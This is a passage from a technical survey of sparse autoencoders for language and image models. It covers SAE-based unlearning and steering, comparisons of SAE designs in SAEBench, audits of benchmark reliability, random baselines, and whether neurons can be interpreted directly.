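Ablation, which sets a latent to zero, had no noticeable effect. In a case study of one question, Farrell and colleagues ablated a closely related latent, and the model still gave the right answer with a probability above 0.99. The answer changed only when they clamped the latent to about −18 or below, although its natural strength in their sample ranged from 0 to about 11. For a token on which the latent has strength 5, ablation subtracts 5dᵢ from the activation, which cancels the latent's contribution. Clamping to −20 subtracts 25dᵢ, which moves the activation to a value that ordinary text never produces.

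Clamping a single latent could remove a few answers with almost no side effects. To cover more topics, Farrell and colleagues clamped between 10 and 50 latents at once. This removed about as much knowledge as RMU, but it did more damage to the model's ability to answer unrelated questions. On ordinary web text, the SAE method seemed to do less harm than RMU.

Farrell and colleagues don't fully explain the extra damage, but their rule for choosing latents probably contributes. They discarded latents active on more than a small share of Wikipedia tokens (they give 1% as an example), then chose the remaining latents most often active on hazardous text. With a 1% cutoff, ten latents could together be active on up to a tenth of ordinary tokens, and each clamp adds a large vector wherever its latent is active.

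Farrell and colleagues also tested whether the edit removes knowledge or merely disrupts the model. They used the original latents to determine when to intervene, but pushed the activation along the decoder directions of random latents. This worked much less well on the newer model, so the original directions mattered. On the older model it worked just as well, so the SAE may have served only to detect the topic and trigger a disruption. RMU has a similar weakness. After RMU, the older model chose option A on 62% of the questions, and Farrell and colleagues cite work that recovered much of the lost knowledge by removing a single direction from the activations.

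Clamping also leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who has them can run the model without the SAE. The method can therefore only protect a model that outsiders use through a company's servers. Farrell and colleagues concluded that either SAEs or the intervention technique would have to change substantially before the method could compete. SAEBench, a benchmark for comparing SAE designs, has since adapted both their test and SHIFT. Other papers that defend or modify the approach include *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) and *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026).

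### Code without regular expressions

The case with the strongest claim to practical use came from Benchify, a company that used a language model to write fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs to find bugs. The tests could not contain regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns, but the model kept using them. According to *Sam Marks's Shortform*, by the first author of the SHIFT paper, the company had already tried better prompts and a second model to rewrite the output. The instructions were so long that when prompting got the model to avoid regular expressions, it broke some other rule.

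Karvonen, Pai and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on three layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to discourage the model from writing regular expressions. They used a billion tokens of Python code and related instructions, and training took around nine hours on one A100 data-centre chip or the equivalent, according to the model card, *sieve coding*. While the model wrote, their program computed a few chosen latents and pushed the activation along those latents' decoder directions. They reported that this beat the baselines, which included detecting and steering with directions from linear probes. They had put together the probes' training examples themselves.

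Marks said that, if the result held up, it would be the first known use of SAEs on a real-world problem. He wasn't surprised that latents could help where good labelled data are hard to get, but he thought someone skilled at generating synthetic data could probably have trained a better probe. He thought there was about a 30% chance that the researchers had been unlucky with their probe data. He was more surprised that latents gave finer control than a prompt, and he guessed that the problem with prompting would disappear in larger models, which follow long instructions better.

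Other readers of his comments proposed a baseline that needs no access to activations. A short program would check the output for regular expressions, discard any block of code that contains them and have the model write it again. Karvonen agreed that this was a strong baseline and would probably do well, and said his team hadn't considered it. He also said that Benchify had not put the SAE system into production because the company was working on other things. The experiment shows that SAE steering can be precise enough for a real specification, but it doesn't show that the company needed it. Karvonen suggested looking for tasks where a text search can't detect failure.

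### Styles and objects in generated images

The most thorough favourable comparison comes from image generation. A diffusion model starts from random noise and turns it into a picture over many small steps. Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, trained one SAE for styles and one for objects on activations from a version of Stable Diffusion, across 50 of these steps. To find the latents for a concept such as the cartoon style, they scored each latent by

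score = (its share of all latent activity on prompts with the concept) − (its share on prompts without it)

The method scores each latent by taking its share of the activity on cartoon prompts and subtracting its share on the rest. A latent with 6% on cartoon prompts and 0.1% on the rest scores 0.059, while one with 10% on both scores zero, however active it is. As the model generates an image, the method multiplies the top-scoring latents by a negative number wherever they are unusually active. As with hazardous biology, this pushes the latents below zero instead of only switching them off.

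The test used UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 50 styles and 20 objects, to compare the method with nine others, most of which fine-tune the model. An image classifier checked whether the unwanted concept was gone and whether the other concepts were still recognisable. The table shows the results, in percent, for the SAE method and the strongest competitor in each category.

| Task and method | Concept removed | Others of the same kind kept | Other kind kept | Average |
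|---|---|---|---|---|
| Styles: SAeUron | 96.8 | 98.7 | 98.1 | 97.9 |
| Styles: ESD | 98.6 | 81.0 | 94.0 | 91.2 |
| Objects: SAeUron | 84.2 | 90.1 | 76.8 | 83.7 |
| Objects: SalUn | 86.9 | 96.4 | 99.6 | 94.3 |

The SAE method performed best at removing styles because it left the other styles intact. It came second at removing objects, far behind SalUn. After it removed an object, the classifier recognised the requested style in only 77% of the images, so the edit had also changed how the whole picture looked.

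The SAE method also withstood an attack that searches for a short prefix to bring the concept back, while the competing methods performed much worse under it. It also kept its accuracy better when Cywiński and Deja removed six styles one after another. However, they trained the SAEs on prompts that named the same styles and objects as the benchmark, and the method was less accurate on concepts missing from the SAE's training data. It also slows generation by about 10% and, as in Farrell and colleagues' work, erases nothing from the model's weights.

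### One latent or many

Removal works best when very few latents represent a concept and those latents represent little else. Cywiński and Deja needed an average of only about two latents per object to tell the benchmark's objects apart in most steps. Hazardous biology is much harder to isolate because models use many of the same concepts for harmless biology, and questions about different topics activate different latents.

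SHIFT is an apparent exception, because ablating 55 latents throughout the model did no lasting harm. But Marks and colleagues needed the edited model to answer only one yes-or-no question, so it didn't matter whether it could still write about women. Retraining could also repair whatever the ablation had broken. In a chat model, ablating 55 latents would affect every conversation in which they are active. When Anthropic steered a single latent, this affected topics where the latent isn't known to be active.

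Researchers could try to give each unwanted concept its own latent. *SAEmnesia* (2025) argues that ordinary training may spread a concept over several latents, which makes removal take more computation, and proposes using concept labels during training to tie each concept to one latent. This would help a developer who has a fixed list of styles to block. But it gives up the advantage of training without labels, and a developer who has labelled examples could instead use a difference in means or fine-tune the model.

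## Do newer designs of sparse autoencoder do better on practical tasks?

Newer designs reconstruct activations more accurately than the original SAE at the same L0, but this has brought little reliable improvement in classifying text or steering models. The strongest case for a practical improvement is that Matryoshka SAEs suffer less from feature absorption. However, part of the evidence for this comes from two tests that *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) advises researchers to stop using.

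### What each design changes

In the original design, now known as the ReLU SAE, the sparsity penalty causes shrinkage, and the ReLU leaves a latent on even when its value is barely above zero. Gated SAEs use one calculation to determine whether a latent is active and another to set its strength. The penalty applies only to the first, so it no longer pushes the strengths down. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent, set anything below it to zero and leave anything above it unchanged. They penalise the number of active latents instead of their strength. TopK SAEs replace the penalty with a fixed limit, keeping only the k strongest latents on each token. BatchTopK SAEs apply the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so a complicated token can use more latents than a simple one.

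Suppose four latents have the values 5, 2, 0.4 and 0.3 on one token and 6, 5, 4 and 0.2 on the next. A ReLU SAE keeps all eight values. TopK with k = 2 keeps 5 and 2 on the first token and 6 and 5 on the second, so it drops the 4. BatchTopK keeps the four largest of the eight values, one on the first token and three on the second. JumpReLU with thresholds of 1 keeps two on the first token and three on the second.

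Matryoshka SAEs change what the latents have to achieve together. Training adds up the reconstruction errors of several nested dictionaries:

L = Σ_w ‖x − x̂_w‖²

Here x̂_w is the activation rebuilt from only the first w latents. In one set of SAEs that Chanin trained, w took the values 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768. The first 2,048 latents therefore had to reconstruct the activation reasonably well by themselves, and the later ones could add detail.

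A transcoder takes the input to one component of the model and predicts that component's output, so its latents represent a step of the computation rather than the contents of one activation. Researchers use transcoders mainly to trace how a model reaches an answer. The usual benchmark for SAE designs doesn't cover them.

### Feature absorption

Absorption can happen whenever one concept implies another. The word "snake" always starts with S, so suppose the model represents it as s + n, where s is a direction for words starting with S and n is a direction for snakes. Both have length 1 and are at right angles. An SAE with one latent for each direction would activate both at strength 1, for a sparsity penalty of 2λ. But if the snake latent points along s + n, it can reconstruct the activation alone, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. The "starts with S" latent then doesn't activate on "snake",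 because the snake latent already includes the s direction. Designs that limit the number of active latents also favor absorption, because it lets them use one latent instead of two.

The "starts with S" latent would still fire on most S words, so its label would look right. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a latent might fire on 95% of S words and miss an arbitrary 5%. The Arabic-script latent that missed the prefix "al-" may be another case. A filter that relied on such a latent would have gaps that nobody could predict from the label, and ablating the latent would leave the concept in place wherever another latent had absorbed it.

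A Matryoshka SAE discourages absorption. If the "snake" latent is outside the smallest dictionary, that dictionary has to reconstruct the input without it. The "starts with S" latent then has to fire on "snake", or that reconstruction will lack the "starts with S" component.

### The SAEBench ranking

Karvonen and colleagues compared more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, trained on the same data in the same order. The seventh design, P-annealing, keeps the ReLU and gradually changes the penalty during training. Most results are for Gemma-2-2B with dictionaries of about 65,000 latents. The last column of the table shows where Matryoshka SAEs did best at an L0 of roughly 40 to 200.

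| Test | What a good score means | Matryoshka best? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | The model still predicts text well when it runs on the SAE's reconstruction | No |
| Interpretability | A language model can predict from a latent's label which texts activate it | No |
| Sparse probing | A single latent classifies texts well | Yes |
| Absorption | Few latents take over another latent's job | Yes |
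| RAVEL | Changing latents alters one fact about a city or person but not others | Yes |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Zeroing a few latents removes a misleading cue from a classifier | Yes |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Zeroing the latents for one class harms only the classifier for that class | Yes |
| Unlearning | Clamping latents removes hazardous biology answers but not others | No |

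In RAVEL, for example, an edit should make the model place Paris in Japan while it still says that Parisians speak French.

The designs ranked differently on reconstruction, where BatchTopK was best at an L0 below 100, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-annealing and ReLU. A researcher who chose a design by reconstruction alone would therefore have rejected the one that did best on five of the eight tests. Karvonen and colleagues give an extreme example of why reconstruction can mislead. An SAE with unlimited latents could have one for every possible activation, so it would reconstruct them all perfectly with an L0 of 1 without explaining anything.

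Larger dictionaries generally improved reconstruction and interpretability, but most designs got worse at absorption and SCR as the number of latents grew from 4,000 to 65,000. Matryoshka SAEs generally improved on SCR and got only slightly worse on absorption. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because other designs split concepts into narrower latents as they grow, while Matryoshka SAEs also keep the broad ones.

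The advantage often disappeared at an L0 above 200, and Matryoshka SAEs had no lead on SCR in the much smaller Pythia-160M. The old ReLU design came last on reconstruction, yet it gave the best single-latent probes at an L0 above 200. Karvonen and colleagues also acknowledge that simpler methods beat SAEs on several of these tasks, so SAEBench can help someone choose between SAEs, but a high rank doesn't mean that an SAE is worth using.

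### Scoring the removal of a bias

The SCR test turns SHIFT, the procedure that removed gender from a profession classifier, into an automatic score. It starts with the same kind of one-sided biographies, or with product reviews in which sentiment predicts the type of product. A second classifier, trained to detect the unwanted cue, replaces the person who judged the latents. The test zeroes the latents that matter most to this second classifier and measures the accuracy A of the original one on balanced data:

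SCR = (A_ablated − A_biased) / (A_ideal − A_biased)

The ideal accuracy comes from a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. If ablation raises the biased classifier's accuracy from 60% to 74%, and the ideal accuracy is 95%, the score is 14/35, or 0.4. A negative score means ablation made the classifier worse.

For their main results, Karvonen and colleagues set 20 latents to zero, few enough for a person to inspect. Matryoshka and similar designs outperformed the others by 30 to 40% on spurious correlation removal (SCR) and feature absorption.

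### Better reconstruction without better probes

Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels compared SAE probes by the release date of the SAE design. They found that any improvement with newer designs was marginal and not statistically significant, although the newer SAEs had better reconstructions at the same sparsity.

This seems to conflict with Matryoshka's win on sparse probing, but SAEBench's main results use one latent per probe, while Kantamneni and colleagues usually used 16 or 128. Absorption should harm one-latent probes most, because a larger probe for words starting with S can also include the snake latent. The SAEBench probing scores also fell within a narrow range, so even a consistent lead would make little practical difference.

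### Readable latents and steering

*Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* tests whether SAEs with higher interpretability scores are also better for steering. It covers 90 SAEs across three models, five designs and six levels of sparsity, but no Matryoshka SAEs. Interpretability scores come from SAEBench and steering scores from the AxBench procedure. The paper compares the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if they agree on every pair of SAEs and 0 if they agree on half. Tau was 0.298, meaning the rankings agreed on about 65% of pairs. The correlation was strongest in the sparsest SAEs, with a tau of 0.54 at an L0 of about 50, and disappeared at the highest L0 levels.

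Many latents steer badly regardless of their labels, so the paper repeats the test with latents chosen for steering. To choose them, it turns up each latent and measures the change in −log p, where p is the probability of the model's most likely next token. For example, if p rises from 0.2 to 0.7, the change is −1.25. Latents that cause a large change in either direction are candidates. Among the selected latents, tau fell to 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

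The table compares designs by steering score, on AxBench's scale of 0 to 2. Each score is the average of the paper's figures for the three models. The middle column gives the scores when latents are selected using Arad and colleagues' output score.

| Design | No selection | Selected by output score | Selected by change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.155 | 0.233 | 0.346 |
| Gated | 0.124 | 0.278 | 0.280 |
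| TopK | 0.169 | 0.256 | 0.309 |
| JumpReLU | 0.133 | 0.244 | 0.315 |
| BatchTopK | 0.163 | 0.289 | 0.444 |

For steering, the choice of latents matters more than the choice of autoencoder design. Without selecting latents, the oldest design steers about as well as the best of the newer ones. It comes last with one selection rule and second with the other. BatchTopK does well in all three columns, but its best average is about half of what prompting scored in AxBench, which used different concepts and layers.

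The new rule's advantage over the output score is smaller than the paper's headline figure of 52.52%. That figure is the average difference, in percentage points, between the two rules' gains over no selection. Compared directly with the output score, the new rule raised the average steering score by 41%, 37% and 13% on the three models. The new rule also benefited because the paper tried several groups of latents for each SAE and kept the group that steered best.

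### Which scores are reliable?

Small differences between designs mean little if the scores are noisy. Chanin, one of the SAEBench researchers, ran the tests five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE with different random seeds. He used the variation to calculate how far apart two SAEs' scores must be, with one run each, before the difference is likely to be real.

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
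|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Probing on 113 datasets, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Original SAEBench probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The TPP threshold is almost as large as the score. SAEBench added the probing test in the second row after publication, using datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues collected. Its scores are much steadier than those of the original probing test, which uses five datasets.

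Chanin also tracked the scores of four SAEs during training, because a steady score can still measure the wrong thing. Most scores rose, as they should. But SCR and TPP scores fell when the tests zeroed 500 latents, as if training made the SAEs worse. SCR scores with ten latents also fell for both BatchTopK SAEs.

The strongest evidence against SCR and TPP comes from artificial activations, which Chanin built from 16,384 known directions. He could therefore measure how well each of 35 trained SAEs had recovered those directions, and compare them with a perfect SAE made from the directions themselves. On SCR with ten latents, the perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the trained ones. With 500 latents, SCR scores had a correlation of −0.64 with the SAEs' true quality, so better SAEs tended to score worse. For TPP with ten latents, the correlation was about zero. Probing with 16 latents did much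 better, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.87 on concepts that the SAEs could be expected to represent at least partly.

Chanin concludes that nobody should use SCR or TPP to evaluate SAEs. This removes much of the support for two of Matryoshka's five wins. The case against SCR is weaker at the setting Karvonen and colleagues relied on, 20 latents, where its correlation with true quality was still positive on the main artificial model. But when Chanin changed how often the artificial concepts occurred or how much their strengths varied, the correlation for 10 latents ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. So even if a large lead on SCR isn't noise, it may reflect something other than quality.

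Matryoshka SAEs' lead on single-latent probing is also uncertain, because that version of the test is noisy and the scores were close. The RAVEL result looks more reliable. Chanin didn't audit the absorption score, because it is meant to detect one fault, not to measure overall quality. So there is good evidence that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption, but weaker evidence that they are better in general.

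Differences within a design are even harder to detect. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many nested widths each training step used. He drew the widths at random, as in Google DeepMind's later Gemma Scope 2 collection, and trained each version from three random seeds. The versions differed by clearly more than chance on only seven of 34 scores, and four of those seven measured reconstruction or related properties. On nine scores, a different version did best with each seed. A researcher who trains each version once and reports the best could easily mistake the effect of a random seed for an improvement.

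In another check, Chanin shuffled an SAE's decoder directions among its latents, so that each latent would push the model towards the wrong concept. The probing and interpretability scores stayed the same within noise, because they depend only on when latents fire, but the RAVEL score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. An SAE could therefore get a high interpretability score even if its decoder were useless, which helps to explain why these scores predict steering so poorly.

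### Training for something other than reconstruction

Kantamneni and Engels suggest training SAEs with a loss that rewards downstream task performance or more interpretable latents, even if reconstruction gets slightly worse. They mention that Goodfire, an interpretability company, had already prioritized steering in some of its SAEs. *SAEmnesia* uses concept labels for a similar purpose in image generators.

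BeFOND, a design from October 2026, tries to improve the latents without training on any particular task. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) argues that a standard encoder is too simple for overlapping directions. A standard encoder computes each latent from one fixed weighted sum, and the paper proves that for a simple model of the data, no such sum can always give the right probability that a concept is present. BeFOND has no encoder. It updates all the latents repeatedly for each activation, and latents with overlapping directions compete. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the activation (1.2, 1.6) overlapped with all three directions, but once the third latent accounts for all of it, nothing remains for the other two to explain. BeFOND also adjusts its learning steps so that rare concepts don't learn more slowly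 than common ones.

Vafaii and colleagues report that, on Gemma-2-2B, BeFOND beat JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on both sparse probing and RAVEL. With 524,000 latents, it matched Gemma Scope's SAEs at probing after training on about 6 million tokens, whereas they were trained on 8 billion. It kept improving as the dictionary grew, while the other designs mostly levelled off.

These results are more convincing than a lead on SCR would be, because they come from the tests that held up best in Chanin's audit (Chanin is also a co-author of this paper). But using fewer tokens doesn't necessarily take less computing power, since BeFOND takes repeated steps on each one. The probing result compares BeFOND only with other SAEs, so it doesn't show that BeFOND would beat a linear probe.

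## Do they beat random directions and the model's own neurons?

Fully trained SAEs beat SAEs with completely random decoder directions at reconstructing activations and editing facts. But they barely beat SAEs whose directions had to stay fairly close to their random starting points. Comparing SAE designs with one another, as SAEBench does, can't show this. The evidence on neurons, which need no extra training, is more recent and includes few direct comparisons with SAE latents.

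A random control matters because an SAE has so many latents. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 numbers, and an SAE for them may have 73,728 latents. Among that many random directions, a typical one would have a cosine of about 0.02 with the model's direction for, say, French text, but the closest would have about 0.09. A latent with the closest direction would tend to be a little more active on French text, and a test that picks the best latent for each concept could find it. Its score would come from the size of the dictionary and the information already in the activation. To measure what training contributed, we have to subtract the score of a random SAE.

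### Artificial activations with known directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested SAEs on artificial activations built from known directions. Each activation had 100 numbers and was the sum of about 20 directions from a set of 3,200 random ones. They trained four SAE designs, each with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so the SAEs had the right size and sparsity, which nobody knows for a real model.

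When all the directions were equally common, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the directions. In the BatchTopK SAE, only 3 of the 3,200 directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the directions. In a more realistic version, the most common directions appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs then explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the directions and the others recovered 7% to 9%.

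A set of 3,200 directions covers a 100-dimensional space densely enough to reconstruct activations well without including the true directions. If the directions are random, the one closest to a given activation usually has a cosine of about 0.3 with it, and so accounts for about a tenth of the activation's squared length. Each further direction can account for about a tenth of what is left, so 20 well-chosen directions account for most of the activation.

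Almost all the directions that the SAEs found were among the most common. This could matter for safety uses, since the requests a developer most wants to catch may be rare in the SAE's training text. This result fits the earlier finding that the largest SAE trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had no latent for about 40% of London's boroughs.

TopK's success with equally common directions shows the task was possible. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's fixed limit on each activation leaves training less room to find alternative solutions. BatchTopK loosens that limit and reconstructed real activations better than TopK in SAEBench, so someone choosing by reconstruction would have picked the design that did far worse here. The artificial directions occurred independently of one another, unlike real concepts. Korznikov and colleagues expect realistic correlations to make recovery harder.

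### SAEs with random parts

For real activations nobody has a list of the true directions, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three partly random ones. They trained all of them on the same 500 million tokens, mainly using layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

- The *frozen decoder* keeps its random decoder directions throughout training, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
- The *frozen encoder* keeps its random encoder weights, so training can change only the threshold at which each latent switches on and what it adds to the reconstruction.
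- The *soft-frozen decoder* lets each decoder direction move, but only as long as its cosine with the starting direction stays at 0.8 or above.

The soft-frozen version came very close to the fully trained SAEs. It explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85%, and its latents' labels predicted which texts activated them about 88% of the time, compared with 90%. On RAVEL, the fact-editing test, it matched or beat the trained SAE. The paper's headline figures for one-latent probing are 0.69 for a baseline and 0.72 for a trained SAE, a gap below Chanin's threshold for a reliable difference on this test.

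Korznikov and colleagues tried this version because they had noticed that the training loss levelled off early, while the decoder directions were still close to their starting points. They suggest that training may mostly teach the encoder which of many nearly random directions to combine, though they don't claim to have confirmed this.

However, "near random" is misleading in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction d at the edge of the permitted range can be written as

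d = 0.8 r + 0.6 u

where r is the random starting direction and u is any direction at right angles to it. Training can choose u freely, and almost every direction in this space is nearly at right angles to r. A latent can therefore reach a cosine of about 0.6 with whatever concept it is learning, compared with 0.09 for the luckiest of 73,728 random directions. The soft-frozen SAE has probably learned a lot, so its success doesn't show that the tests ignore learning.

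The completely frozen versions are stricter controls, and they did worse on some tests. Explained variance fell to 58% with a frozen decoder and 60% with a frozen encoder. On RAVEL, the trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.72 to 0.74 at an L0 of 160 or more, compared with 0.57 to 0.62 for the frozen decoder and 0.63 for the frozen encoder at an L0 of 160. The differences were much smaller in probing. At an L0 of 225, a single latent was 70% accurate for both the trained and frozen-decoder SAEs and 65% accurate for the frozen-encoder SAE, where guessing gives 50%. About 30% of the frozen encoder's latents had labels that worked more than 70% of the time.

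The SAE with a frozen decoder still has an encoder trained to work with the decoder's random directions. When Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a trained SAE, it scored only about half as high on RAVEL as the SAE with the frozen decoder. The two experiments used different SAEs, but the contrast suggests that a matching encoder and decoder matter more for editing than the right directions.

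One-latent probing and label scores are therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the model's concepts. Reconstruction and RAVEL scores do reflect something that training adds, but an SAE can score well on either without it. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves, and recommend the partly random versions as a minimum test for new designs.

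SAEs clearly beat random directions in the matching study by Yang and colleagues. A random dictionary did worse than the raw activations on all 12 tasks, while the learned dictionary did better than them on all 12 with Gemma-2-9B. When matching Chinese terms to English ones, for example, the random dictionary scored 0.533, the raw activations 0.650 and the SAE 0.754. An SAE with a frozen decoder and a trained encoder would be a harder baseline to beat.

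Another test is to randomise the language model instead of the SAE. Researchers trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and found that common summary scores often can't show whether an SAE has captured anything the model learned, although some latents from trained models clearly reflect learned computation. One possible reason is that the text itself already mixes many concepts, and a random network largely preserves that mixture. A latent for a particular word could then get a good label even though the network can't use the word.

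### Do two SAEs find the same latents?

Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random seeds learn substantially different latents. If SAEs found the model's own concepts, two trained on the same activations should find mostly the same ones. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) varies the amount of training data instead, comparing SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million.

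Most scores hardly depended on the amount of training data. Reconstruction was modestly worse with 5 million tokens, 1% of the full amount, and generally very close to the full-data result with 25 million. One-latent probing scores stayed about the same, and SAEs trained on less data sometimes did better. Label scores went up in some configurations and down in others. Only unlearning scores varied widely, and more data didn't consistently improve them.

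The latents changed much more. To compare two SAEs, Ghosh and colleagues paired each latent in one with a latent in the other so that the total similarity was as high as possible, then counted the pairs whose directions were close. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of the latents had a close match in the full-data SAE after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. More data makes latents more reproducible, but most still had no close match when the SAE already behaved almost like the full-data one.

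Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, with enough data, the latents should converge if there is only one best solution and training finds it. There may well be more than one. Suppose one SAE has two latents with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another has two with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). Both pairs span the same plane, so they can describe the same activations if latents can combine freely, but the best match between them has a cosine of only 0.8. Sparsity should favour one pair over the other, but only weakly if the concepts often occur together or are too rare to affect the loss much.

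Ghosh and colleagues say later work supports this explanation. Lan and colleagues found that the spaces spanned by different SAEs' latents are similar, even for different language models. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the latents that change with the seed contribute little to reconstruction or prediction, and lie in small groups of dimensions that do recur across seeds. So SAEs trained with different seeds may represent the same information with different latents, and most of their usefulness may come from the latents they share.

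This instability may hardly matter for a classifier, since another latent can do the same job. It matters more when a person has to interpret the latents. Someone who has judged 55 latents irrelevant to a profession classifier would have to judge a new list after retraining the SAE. A latent that appears in only one SAE is also weak evidence that the model has the corresponding concept.

### Are neurons readable after all?

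A model's own neurons don't have this problem, because everyone who studies the model gets the same ones. These neurons are in each layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP). Each one computes a number, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the activation. A neuron therefore works much like a latent, with a condition that switches it on and a direction it adds.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata argues that the field misread the evidence for polysemantic neurons. He had helped to establish the idea that neurons mix unrelated concepts, but he now argues that the Inception v1 neuron for cat faces and the fronts of cars detects V shapes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) adds that the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. Cammarata attributes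 the many confusing neurons in Inception v1's last layer to flaws in its architecture. He reports that 99% to 100% of the layer's neurons are easy to interpret when the model has later architectural improvements but the same size and training data.

For language models, he estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative activity) have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, while at OpenAI, he interpreted only 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons. He now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 of them have one main meaning, according to the Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026).

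These percentages measure different things, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in a survey of the reactions. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains the older standard. GPT-4 wrote a short description of each neuron, and only 5,203 neurons had a description that accounted for more than half of the variance in their activity. A neuron can have one main meaning and still fail that test if it also responds weakly to many other things or if the description is poor.

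"One main job" is also defined loosely. Cammarata describes a neuron that responded to "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which no longer contains "iy". He calls this growth recursive generalization and counts the result as one job with offshoots. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the definition is too loose and that several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. IBTimes UK quotes him as calling the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He also doubts that understanding some of what a neuron does guarantees a complete picture, since a neuron that looks harmless could do something quite different in combination with others.

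A loose description of a neuron should fail to predict when the neuron will fire on new text. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to the essay, reports that neurons are predictable as well as sparse and easy to describe. But one of its examples, a neuron for Colorado, also fires, though rarely, on tornadoes. A filter built on that neuron would have the same problem as one built on a latent with an incomplete label.

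Part of the disagreement may come from looking only at what activates a neuron. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on two seemingly unrelated prompts, one about a password cracker and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it contributes "John" to the output, for John the Ripper and for the apostle. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Arad and colleagues drew the same distinction between a latent's input and output scores. It suggests that neurons may be easier to use for steering than for detection.

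### Neurons and latents on the same tasks

If neurons are as readable as Cammarata believes, SAEs lose much of their original purpose. Studying neurons requires no training, leaves no reconstruction error and doesn't depend on a random seed. SAEs could still help where a model spreads a concept over many neurons, because a single latent might capture it. They can also describe the whole activation at a layer, including what attention and earlier layers added, whereas each neuron describes only its own contribution.

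Comparisons so far have had mixed results. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs, and used them to trace how a model reaches its answers. This removes one reason to prefer SAE latents for such tracing, but the comparison measured sparsity rather than performance on a practical task.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on safety tasks in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They or a Claude agent chose the neurons based on the passages that activated them, their descriptions and what they add to the output. As detectors of harmful text, these neurons generally beat keyword and similarity search but usually lost to classifiers trained on labelled examples. In steering, they did about as well as trained methods. Like SAE latents, neurons therefore seem less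 useful for detection than an ordinary classifier when a developer has labelled examples. Without labels, neurons take less work to try first than an SAE that someone still has to train.

SHIFT is still the clearest example of latents outperforming neurons on a practical task. Ablating latents repaired the profession classifier much better than ablating neurons did. But Marks and colleagues compared them on Pythia-70M, a very small model, and Cammarata argues that larger models have narrower neurons that are easier to recognise. Repeating the neuron test on a larger model would show whether such neurons are more useful for this task.

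## Can they find patterns in text data that nobody has named?

SAEs have mostly found more unnamed patterns in text than the alternatives, including language models asked to look for them. But those language models date from 2024 and 2025, and a linear probe can also expose some of the faults that SAEs find in datasets.

Researchers can use an SAE to study a collection of texts rather than a language model. They don't need access to the model that wrote the texts, because they can run them through any "reader" model that already has an SAE and record which latents fire. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, a post about one such project, suggests thinking of the latents as tags on each text. Researchers can also train a new SAE on text embeddings, where each text is represented by a single vector and texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Both methods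 tag every text without anyone deciding beforehand which tags might matter. For this reason, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) consider discovery the proper use of SAEs in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*.

### From latents to hypotheses

Suppose a website's editors know how often readers clicked on each headline and want to learn what attracts readers. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng et al., 2025) presents HypotheSAEs, a method that produces a list of possible answers in three steps.

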